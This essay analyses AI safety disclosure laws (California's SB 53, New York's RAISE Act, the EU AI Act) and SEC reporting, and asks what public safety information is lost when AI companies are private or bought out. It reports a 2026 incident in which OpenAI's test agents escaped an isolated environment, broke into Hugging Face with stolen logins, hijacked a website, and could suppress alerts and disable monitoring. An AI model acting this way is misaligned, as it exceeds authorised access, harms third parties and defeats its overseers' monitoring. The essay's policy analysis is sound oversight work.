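The state thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, so a developer keeps its duties when it leaves the stock exchange. A buyout can even add duties, because the final RAISE text on the New York State Senate website counts the revenue of affiliates, which include all companies under the same control. If a private equity fund bought a developer with $100 million of revenue, the revenue of the fund's other companies could push the developer over the $500 million threshold.

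Developers below that line must provide a shorter report on each new model and still report incidents, but New York's attorney general can seek the main penalties only from large developers. OpenAI takes in $500 million in about eight days. Most AI operators are far below both thresholds. The scan-reading company would have no obligations under these laws, even if it rented its model from a developer that did.

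### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, which results would make it act, and how. The framework also covers protection against theft, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models that the company uses internally. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

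For each new model, developers must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's requirements for frameworks and model reports as identical.

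Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks carried out without human supervision, or a model that evades control. A framework therefore need not cover a model that gives bad medical advice to one patient at a time. New York's law also does not count falls in share prices toward the $1 billion.

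Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company selling shares to the public has no such excuse for a false statement in its registration statement.

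### Who checks the developers

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, but lawmakers removed contractors from that protection before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, an amount OpenAI earns in about 22 minutes.

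Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders check some promises themselves. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's commitments with what it had published about its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group found risk assessments missing, including one on loss of control over the models. This may breach SB 53, which holds large developers to their own frameworks. The group could raise the issue without access to confidential files, but only the attorney general can ask a court to impose a penalty.

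In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic approach. They argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, so lawmakers should first require companies to produce evidence about the risks. They also accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but also have a professional stake in it.

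### What stays confidential

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, including its date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. The state can share them with the legislature and the governor, but LAist reports that even they may receive versions with trade secrets removed.

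Large developers also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Lawmakers originally intended to make risk assessments for these models public. These assessments are important because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and the law requires no public report until release.

California will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. New York will do the same from 2028. Because there are so few large developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful might identify the company, so officials have a reason to keep it vague.

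Space War reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, contrasts the law's public disclosure with the EU's private disclosure to government agencies. The contrast holds for safety frameworks but largely disappears for incident reports, which California also keeps confidential.

### New York's register of owners

The RAISE Act goes further than SB 53 by requiring large developers to disclose their owners. A large developer must file a statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of the developer or did so in the previous five years. A developer with a listed parent has to name only owners of 50 per cent or more, because securities law already requires large shareholders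 to disclose their stakes.

Developers must renew the statement every two years and whenever the information changes materially, as it nearly always would in a buyout. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, an amount OpenAI takes in every second or so.

It is unclear whether the public will see the owners' names. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the law does not require it to publish the ownership statements. The law exempts incident reports from records requests but has no such exemption for ownership statements. Starting in 2027, a reporter could therefore request a statement, though the developer might resist by claiming that the names are trade secrets.

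### Federal pressure on state laws

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Federal Communications Commission had also suggested that it might override state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, as his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

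An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California was still putting SB 53 into practice in November 2026. But Congress could override both SB 53 and New York's law, and the federal government can challenge them in court. If a federal incident rule is at least as strict as New York's, the state office can let developers follow the federal rule instead and send New York copies of their reports.

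### What the EU requires

All developers of general-purpose models on the EU market must publish a summary of the data they used for training. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of a year's turnover, or roughly $720 million, which is hundreds of times what either American state could impose for one violation.

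A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks.

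A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many that schools and employers use. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers of these systems must report serious incidents to national authorities but not to the public. A school in Lyon could keep using a faulty grading system, unaware that the authority was investigating an incident at another school. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, so whether providers have to file these reports yet depends on which start date applies.

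### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI is the only signatory that is neither listed nor part of a listed group. The others are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. On 3 December they agreed on dates, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

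- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for internal controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. An independent committee of each company's board is to aim to meet by then and review compliance.

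Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the Accord is not binding, and Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) adds that it has no penalties for missing its deadlines. Still, the promised auditors could supply what SB 53 lacks, because they might see test results and internal logs that no watchdog can obtain.

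None of the commitments that Reuters reported requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. A listed company must publish its financial auditor's opinion with its annual accounts, but no equivalent rule covers safety audits. A hospital therefore cannot count on seeing the results unless a company promises to publish them. If an audit found serious faults at Anthropic, securities law might require the company to disclose in a filing any that were material to investors, but OpenAI would have no such duty.

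### How OpenAI's July incident became public

In July 2026, some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. They used stolen login details and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a useful test of the new laws because OpenAI is private, based in California and large enough for the laws to cover.

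| Date in 2026 | Who told the public | What the public learned | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | The company's own announcement |
| Late August | The evaluator METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group | How the agents had behaved and worked together | An outside investigation that OpenAI allowed |
| 4 September | Reuters | OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reporting |
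| 16 September | OpenAI | Six more safety incidents | The company's own announcement |
| Early October | OpenAI | Agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | The company's own report |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | A wider set of allegations about OpenAI's safety practices | A lawsuit |

Hugging Face is also private, so it had no duty to report the attack to the SEC. Data breach laws would have required it to notify people only if the agents had reached certain personal data.

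SB 53 produced none of these disclosures. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

That exclusion appears only in the part of the definition about a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and it applies only to tests "designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skill is arguably not designed to elicit such deception. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer can easily dispute. The RAISE Act uses the same definition, so developers might not have to report a similar attack in New York in 2027 either, although the new state office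 can add reporting requirements.

Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have sent its report to the state in confidence, so its public announcement told people more than the law would have. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the incident. Stricter reporting rules would bind its competitors too, so the request could serve OpenAI's business as well as public safety.

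The May incident shows the limits of relying on a company to disclose its own incidents. Pho's article for Mission Local describes it as undisclosed until Reuters reported it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how OpenAI then announced the six further incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The Reuters report may have prompted that announcement, or OpenAI may already have been preparing it. SB 53 does not require outside auditors, so METR and Redwood could investigate the July attack only because OpenAI allowed it.

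### What California's lawsuit added

Bonta opened an investigation in September, and by 2 October his office had subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers. Bonta had some leverage from OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he cleared the restructuring after OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. As with the sale of ALLETE, an official used approval of a corporate change to obtain promises that securities law would not have required.

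The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and deceiving people about its safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta also alleges that the full extent of the risk is "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports an accusation that OpenAI obstructed state investigations.

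OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. Some of Bonta's evidence does come from OpenAI's own publications, including its admission about disabled monitoring, but the company chose what to publish. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case continues, the state may obtain internal documents, and some could become public as evidence.

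### What Form 8-K might have required

The SEC's cyber incident disclosure item covers only threats to a company's own systems, so it would have fitted Hugging Face better than OpenAI. If Hugging Face had been listed and had judged the break-in material, it would have had to file. OpenAI might not have had to count the part of the attack in which its agents endangered another company's systems. The agents' escape from the test environment might have counted, because it broke through OpenAI's own controls, but OpenAI could have argued that it had started the agents itself.

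A listed OpenAI would also have had to decide whether the incident was material. At a company of its size, the direct costs could easily have been too small to be material, but investors might also have cared about lost customers and government action. OpenAI announced the incident voluntarily on 21 July. If it had judged the incident material that day, its Form 8-K would have been due on 27 July, so a listing would have brought the news forward only if OpenAI had made that judgement well before the announcement. The May hijacking would have been even less likely to count as material.

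An established listed company would have had quarterly reports due on 10 August and 9 November, whether or not it filed a Form 8-K. The November report might have covered California's investigation and the suits that at least eight states had brought over ChatGPT, possibly with an estimate of the losses. The public already knew about most of these cases, but did not know what OpenAI expected them to cost.

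### What the laws add and leave out

The safety frameworks contain information that securities rules have never specifically required, even from listed companies. Regulation S-K, for example, has no item requiring a company to explain which test result would stop it from releasing a model, or how it reviews that decision. A hospital can now read the frameworks before signing a contract and compare OpenAI's commitments with those of its listed competitors. After a release, it can check whether the model report contains the assessments promised in the framework.

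The frameworks do not show whether the developer can afford to keep those commitments. None of the three laws requires it to publish its cash, debts, spending commitments or executives' bonuses. New York's ownership statements may name a private developer's owners, but not the terms of their investment. If an investor could demand repayment unless OpenAI released a model by a certain date, OpenAI would not have to mention this in its framework.

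These AI laws also don't require a developer to describe its dependence on its suppliers. *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* (dornamoini) describes an OpenAI outage in June 2025 that lasted about 12 hours and disabled customer service tools other businesses had built on its models. That November, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many companies, took ChatGPT offline along with X and Spotify. A hospital that pays two AI developers so that one can back up the other needs to know whether both rely on the same cloud company. A listed developer might have to file its cloud contract, but a private one can meet all its duties under these laws without naming the supplier.

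## Judging how much the lost information matters for safety

A buyout can affect safety in two ways. The company stops publishing information that might have prompted safety improvements, and it gets a new owner, who may run it more or less carefully than its previous shareholders did. A reviewer should assess these effects separately, because an owner may run the company carefully even if it publishes nothing, and requiring disclosure may not correct carelessness. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly in mines, hospitals and factories rather than at AI operators.

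### Safety records in mining companies' reports

The clearest evidence on disclosure comes from American mines. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about finance. Any company that reports to the SEC and operates a US mine must now list in its annual and quarterly reports the serious safety violations that inspectors found there, along with proposed fines, legal actions and deaths. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must file a Form 8-K within four business days. Companies must make these disclosures even when the facts are not material to investors.

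The federal mine safety agency had been posting the same records on its website since 2000, typically within a day of an inspection, so the new filings gave the public no new facts and no earlier access to them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used this overlap to measure what a financial report adds to information that is already public.

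An earlier version of the paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), compares 2,726 mines whose owners had to report to the SEC with 23,533 mines whose owners did not. The researchers measured how violations and injuries changed in the first group after the law took effect, then subtracted the change in the second group over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed safety at all mines equally, such as better equipment.

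Violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent at the mines with the new duty, relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. The mines with the duty averaged 8 violations per 100 hours of inspection, so the reduction is roughly one violation per 100 hours. Coal mines with the duty also produced less per hour worked, which added labour costs of about 0.9 per cent of revenue. This drop in productivity suggests the mines changed how they worked as well as their paperwork.

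The disaster itself might have frightened large mining companies more than small ones, which would produce the same pattern. Christensen and colleagues tested this with a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine, and found that the two groups reacted alike. Inspectors might also have been more lenient once their findings appeared in SEC filings, for instance by recording serious violations as minor ones, which companies do not have to disclose. Minor violations should then have risen, but they did not.

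Information that was already public could still change behaviour because few people had read it. The agency's website ranked 54,506th among American sites. It often listed a mine under the name of a subsidiary, and the average company with the new duty owned about 24 mines, so working out one company's record took effort. The annual report, which the chief executive has to certify, puts the whole record in one place.

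Investors also reacted when a company reported an imminent danger on Form 8-K. Its shares fell by 0.41 per cent on average, or about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion, and the median fall was half that. Mutual funds cut their holdings, especially funds that promised to invest responsibly. Both reactions were stronger than when the same kind of violation appeared only on the agency's website.

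### How far the mine result carries over to AI

The mine study shows that a public database does not fully replace a company's own report, even when the database is faster and more complete. NHTSA's crash data and the FDA's device reports may therefore not make up for all the information that a buyout removes from public view.

However, AI operators' SEC filings contain nothing like the mining records. Mine inspectors visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, and apply the same rules to all of them. An AI operator writes its own risk factors, mostly in general terms, and reporting companies mentioned fewer than 2 per cent of their AI incidents. An ordinary annual report is unlikely to reduce AI failures by anywhere near 13 per cent, so losing it is unlikely to raise them by that much.

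The study also covers only the start of reporting, and nobody has measured what happens to safety when reporting stops. A mine that has bought better ventilation may keep it after a buyout, or the new owner may try to recover the 0.9 per cent. Some of the pressure seems to have come through share prices, so the same reporting duty might achieve less at a private company, where only the owner and lenders have money at stake.

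### Nursing homes and hospitals under private equity

Some of the worst results for private owners come from nursing homes. Private equity firms tend to admit healthier patients to the homes they buy, so a simple comparison of death rates would make these homes look safer than they are. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues corrected for this with Medicare records of individual patients. They used the distance between a patient's home and the nearest nursing homes, which affects where someone goes but has little to do with how ill they are. They found that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11 per cent. Nurse staffing, compliance with care standards and patients' well-being declined, which helps to explain the deaths.

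The 11 per cent figure applies to patients who would have gone to a different home if it had been nearer, so it does not mean that every resident faced the same extra risk. Gupta and colleagues describe the overall effects of private equity as "nuanced", with harm to some patients.

The evidence from hospitals is more mixed. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 662,095 stays at 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms and about 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals that were not. After the purchases, conditions that patients acquired in hospital rose by 25.4 per cent relative to the other hospitals. Most of the increase came from falls and from bloodstream infections caused by central lines, which are tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. Infections after surgery doubled from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays (Medical Xpress, 2023), although the hospitals were doing 8.1 per cent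 less surgery.

Slightly fewer patients died in the hospitals that private equity had bought, but the difference disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The researchers think these hospitals were transferring more patients elsewhere, according to Medical Economics' *What happens to patient care after private equity acquires a hospital*. They suggest that staff cuts may have caused the extra infections and falls, but they did not measure staffing at these hospitals.

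Both studies compare private equity with all other owners, including charities and other private companies, so neither compares private companies with listed ones. Medicare also publishes ratings of nursing homes and hospitals regardless of who owns them, so missing securities filings cannot explain the harm. These results are better evidence about what cost-cutting owners do than about what happens when a company stops reporting to the SEC.

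### Injuries and pollution at listed and private companies

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2020), by Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, is more relevant to the question because it follows companies that were listed before private equity bought them. In contrast to the nursing home result, it reports a large and lasting fall in injury rates after such buyouts, and fewer violations of federal workplace safety rules. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall in injury rates at 11 to 15 per cent.

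The job cuts were mostly at workplaces with few injuries, and injuries fell no more at companies that cut more jobs. This is evidence against the possibility that buyers produced the fall by moving dangerous jobs to contractors, whose injuries would be counted elsewhere. A 2018 draft, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety*, adds that injuries did not fall when private equity bought companies that were already private. It links the improvement to relief from the stock market's pressure for short-term results.

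This finding is compatible with the mine study, even though reporting to investors made work safer there. Most listed companies report their profits in detail every quarter but say little about injuries, so managers under pressure to report good profits can cut safety spending without investors noticing. The mining companies had to report violations as well as profits, so investors could see both. An AI operator is more like the ordinary listed company, because its filings contain much about revenue and little about failures, so a buyout could make its product safer.

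Whether that happens probably depends on who pays for the harm. When a worker is injured, the company loses work time and pays more for insurance. Cohn and colleagues found that companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to go public again, which is often a profitable way for the buyer to sell. A nursing home loses much less when a frail resident dies a few months early, and the family may never know that better staffing would have made a difference. A private equity owner has more reason to fix an outage that drives hospitals away than a fault that makes scan-reading software miss a few more tumours a year.

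Evidence on pollution differs by type of private owner. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, studied American greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. After allowing for industry, location and other differences, they found that independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and were less likely to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Companies owned by private equity or similar investors were no different from listed ones. The study does not track companies as they change hands, so cleaner businesses may simply have been more likely to stay independent.

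Some theorists expect listed companies to pollute less than private ones. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues that small shareholders want a company to spend more on avoiding pollution, because each bears little of the cost and breathes the same air as everyone else. Suppose a $10 million repair would prevent $50 million of harm spread evenly over 340 million Americans, and the company would owe no legal damages for that harm. If every American held an equal share of the company, each would pay 3 cents for the repair and gain 15 cents. A sole owner would pay $10 million to gain the same 15 cents.

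Shive and Forster's comparison does not fit this prediction, since independent private companies usually have a few large owners. The votes on AI at Alphabet and Amazon do not fit it well either. Small investors mostly hold shares through funds that vote for them, and they may never learn what the company could have repaired. But among listed companies, Shive and Forster found lower emissions where mutual funds held more of the shares, which suggests that some outside shareholders do influence how companies behave.

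Researchers could make all these comparisons because government agencies collect the same kind of data from companies with different owners. Nobody collects comparable figures on the mistakes of tutoring software or hiring tools, so a claim that private ownership makes such products safer or more dangerous relies on analogy.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are an exception, because the FDA records every recall. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a team including Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University examined 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of the devices had a total of 182 recall events, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

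Listed companies made about 53 per cent of the AI-enabled medical devices studied but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recall events and 98.7 per cent of the recalled units, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That is roughly one recall event for every 3 devices from listed companies and one for every 25 from private ones.

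One explanation is that investors push listed companies to sell devices before testing them properly. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation, meaning tests on real patients or their data. The FDA authorises most AI devices by judging whether they are similar enough to products already on sale, often without requiring a clinical trial.

Size could produce the same pattern. Judging by the number of units recalled, listed companies' devices were in much wider use, and a fault is more likely to be found in 500 hospitals than in 5. Large companies also have more staff to investigate complaints. A listed company that hides a fault risks a lawsuit from investors as well as from patients, so it may recall a product sooner. In that case, a high number of recalls would partly reflect good behaviour. Listed companies may also make more complicated products, such as whole scanners with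 built-in AI.

Without figures on how often hospitals use each device, researchers cannot tell which of these explanations is correct. A hospital therefore should not expect a vendor to become safer by going private.

### Which AI developers publish most about their models

A stock market listing also does not reliably make a developer open about its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers of general-purpose models on what they disclose about topics like training data, model access and monitoring after release. When it came out in December 2025, eight of the 13 were private, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

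Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* has scored six companies in every edition since 2023. Among those six, Meta, which is publicly listed, and OpenAI, which is private, fell from the top two places to the bottom two. AI21 Labs, a private Israeli company, rose to first place and Anthropic to second. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* links the changes to what the companies published. Meta released no technical report for its main model, Llama 4, and Google, whose parent company is also listed, released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

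Across all 13 companies, private companies were not consistently more open than listed ones, although comparing only Meta and AI21 would suggest they were. IBM, which is listed, scored highest with 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney, both private at the time, shared the lowest score of 14. Scores varied far more within the listed and private groups than between them.

The index counts disclosures but does not test whether a model is safe or whether its developer's disclosures are true. Many of the questions also changed for 2025, so part of a company's drop in score may come from harder questions. Even so, a school choosing between two developers would learn more from their published documents than from whether they are publicly traded.

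### Altman's argument for staying private

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that safety can be a reason to stay private. In an interview on 11 September 2026, he called this an "ill-advised moment" to go public, given everything happening with AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had discussed pausing as its models reach new levels of capability, to give safety work time to catch up. He said the company therefore had to be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He was happy, he said, to do the safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

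The injury study gives this argument some support, since injuries fell after companies escaped the stock market's short-term pressure. Technology journalists have noticed the same pressure at AI developers. In *The real reason not to IPO*, Albergotti (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic began as research laboratories with no revenue targets or Wall Street analysts to worry about.

But OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO before its worst safety incident became public. The New York Times reported in June that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027, as Ma recounts. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A main consideration in June was SpaceX's share price, which had jumped after its listing and then fallen sharply. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. According to Fortune,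 he had also told a podcast in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company. Safety may have become a real reason for the delay by September, but probably not the only one.

Staying private also doesn't free OpenAI from investors. It shrank its latest funding round and cut the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that the company had secured about $11 billion by early November, that some investors had reduced their commitments, and that it planned to approach wealthy individuals. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that backers still had concerns about the valuation in early December. A company in that position has good reason to show investors rapid growth, and a long pause would make that harder.

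Some private investors also attach conditions. Amazon's $35 billion depends on a listing or a technological milestone, which could discourage a pause. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that people close to the autumn round described it as a bridge to a listing. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, its results over the coming months will help set its share price, so the freedom Altman describes may be weakest just before the listing.

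Anthropic delayed training soon after it went public, but its founders control the shareholder vote. Managers without that control might find such a delay harder to defend. OpenAI could adopt a similar voting structure when it goes public, which would address much of Altman's concern about shareholders.

His argument also leaves out who would check OpenAI's decisions. If the company pauses a model, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did so for safety, how long the pause lasted or what it gave up. If it decides not to pause, they may never hear that anyone suggested it. California requires no routine audits, and outside investigators see only what OpenAI lets them see. But in the same week as Altman's interview, Anthropic, also still private, promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company, Ma reports.

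A private company can publish audited accounts and quarterly updates on its risks. It can also voluntarily register its shares with the SEC without listing them, and accept the reporting duties that follow. Altman has given a reason to keep new shareholders from influencing OpenAI's releases, but OpenAI could disclose more to the public without giving them any votes.

### A way to grade the loss

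The evidence suggests what to ask about each piece of information the public would lose in a buyout, though it does not support one verdict on all buyouts. A reviewer can begin with the last annual report and the company's later filings, and cross out any items with no real content. Incidents the company would never have reported do not count as a loss. The reviewer then gives each remaining item three scores and multiplies them.

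| Score | How severe is the harm that the information could help prevent? | Does another public source supply it? | Would anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only investors lose money | Yes, in time and in a form that people use | Nobody could |
| 1 | Short disruption, or small losses to users | Partly, late or with difficulty | Someone could ask questions but change little |
| 2 | Serious injury, exposure of sensitive records or loss of an essential service | No, or too late to help | Someone has the power and the time to stop, switch or restrict the system |
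| 3 | Many deaths or serious injuries | Not used | Not used |

The result runs from 0 to 12. A score of 0 means no loss, 1 to 3 a small loss, 4 to 6 a moderate one, and 8 or more a large one. Because the columns are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the result zero, so even a severe danger scores 0 if a regulator already publishes the same warning and hospitals read it.

The mine study is a reason to give that zero sparingly. The safety agency's website already contained everything that mining companies later put in their reports, yet including it in the reports reduced injuries. A database should score 0 only if an ordinary customer can search it by the company's name, see the whole record and understand it, and otherwise it should score 1.

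| Information lost or never published | Severity | Other source | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scan-reading vendor's cash and debts | 2: a hospital could lose support for software it relies on | 2: none | 2: the hospital can line up another supplier | 8 |
| The same vendor's warning that AI may be inaccurate | 2 | 0: everyone knows it | 0 | 0 |
| The number of crashes at a robotaxi operator | 2 | 0: NHTSA publishes each crash under the company's name | 2: a city or passenger can respond | 0 |
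| A cyberattack on a tutoring company that exposed no personal data | 1 | 2: perhaps none | 2: schools can disconnect the software | 4 |
| PowerSchool's account of how it oversaw contractors | 2: medical and custody records | 2: a lawsuit, after the theft | 1: districts could ask questions but not switch quickly | 4 |
| OpenAI's full accounts and spending commitments | 3 | 1: press reports on its fundraising | 1: few officials could do more than ask | 3 |

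People will reasonably disagree about some of these scores, so a reviewer should check whether changing one score would alter the decision. If a publicly listed lender publishes the value of its loan to the scan-reading vendor, the second score in the first row drops to 1 and the result to 4. The hospital would then have some warning of trouble, though less than the vendor's accounts would give.

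The method grades only lost information. A buyout that scores zero can still put patients at risk if the new owner cuts the staff who test the software, as the nursing home study suggests. A reviewer should therefore ask the buyer separately about its plans for testing, support and security, and about who would pay if the product failed.

The score for action can also be low because the law is weak, even when the lost information matters. OpenAI's accounts score only 3, although the possible harm is the most severe in the table, because few officials could use them to change anything. If a regulator had the power to question a release when a developer was short of money, the score for action would rise to 2 and the result to 6. A hospital deciding what to do this year should score the powers that people have now, while a legislator should also score the powers that the proposed law would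 create.

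## Writing disclosure duties that survive a buyout

Once a reviewer knows which lost information matters, someone with the power to make the company publish it must do so. The four available tools differ most in who sees the information.

| Tool | Who can use it | Who sees the information | Who enforces it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC reporting for large private companies | Congress, and the SEC for some parts | Everyone | The SEC, and investors who sue | Companies judge harm to outsiders immaterial |
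| A law tied to a company's activity or size | Congress, state legislatures and some regulators | Everyone, unless the law keeps reports confidential | A regulator or attorney general | Vague triggers, trade secret claims and small fines |
| A condition on a sale or licence | A regulator whose approval the company needs | Depends on the wording | The same regulator | The condition lapses on resale, or nobody checks it |
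| A customer's contract | Customers with bargaining power | Usually only the customer | The customer, by suing or leaving | Confidentiality clauses, and standard terms for small customers |

### Bringing large private companies into SEC reporting

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, proposes extending SEC reporting to companies like OpenAI. It would reverse the 2012 changes that raised the number of shareholders a company can have before it must report, and would count more employee shareholders toward that number. It would also count each person who invested through a special purpose vehicle as a shareholder.

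They would also cap fundraising under Regulation D, the SEC rules that most private placements rely on. One version would make a company start reporting once it had 250 shareholders or had raised $1 billion over its lifetime. OpenAI raised $87 billion in its spring 2026 round alone, not counting Amazon's conditional money.

The brief also proposes a new Form 8-K item for reporting when an AI system materially affects a company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. Unlike the existing cyber item, the new one could cover a faulty update that the company released itself. In a new section of Form 10-K, companies would explain how they test and monitor their AI, who is accountable for it, and which suppliers of models, data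 and computing they rely on. Machine-readable labels would let outsiders compare companies.

To show that current filings fall short, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. A small language model classified two thirds of the readable ones as good news. Most concerned deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. This evidence is weaker than it looks because no item of Form 8-K specifically requires companies to report AI failures, and they report no human check of the model's labels.

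The statute sets the threshold number of holders, so only Congress can change it. But the SEC can define who counts as a holder of record and add items to its forms, so it could adopt much of the plan without new legislation.

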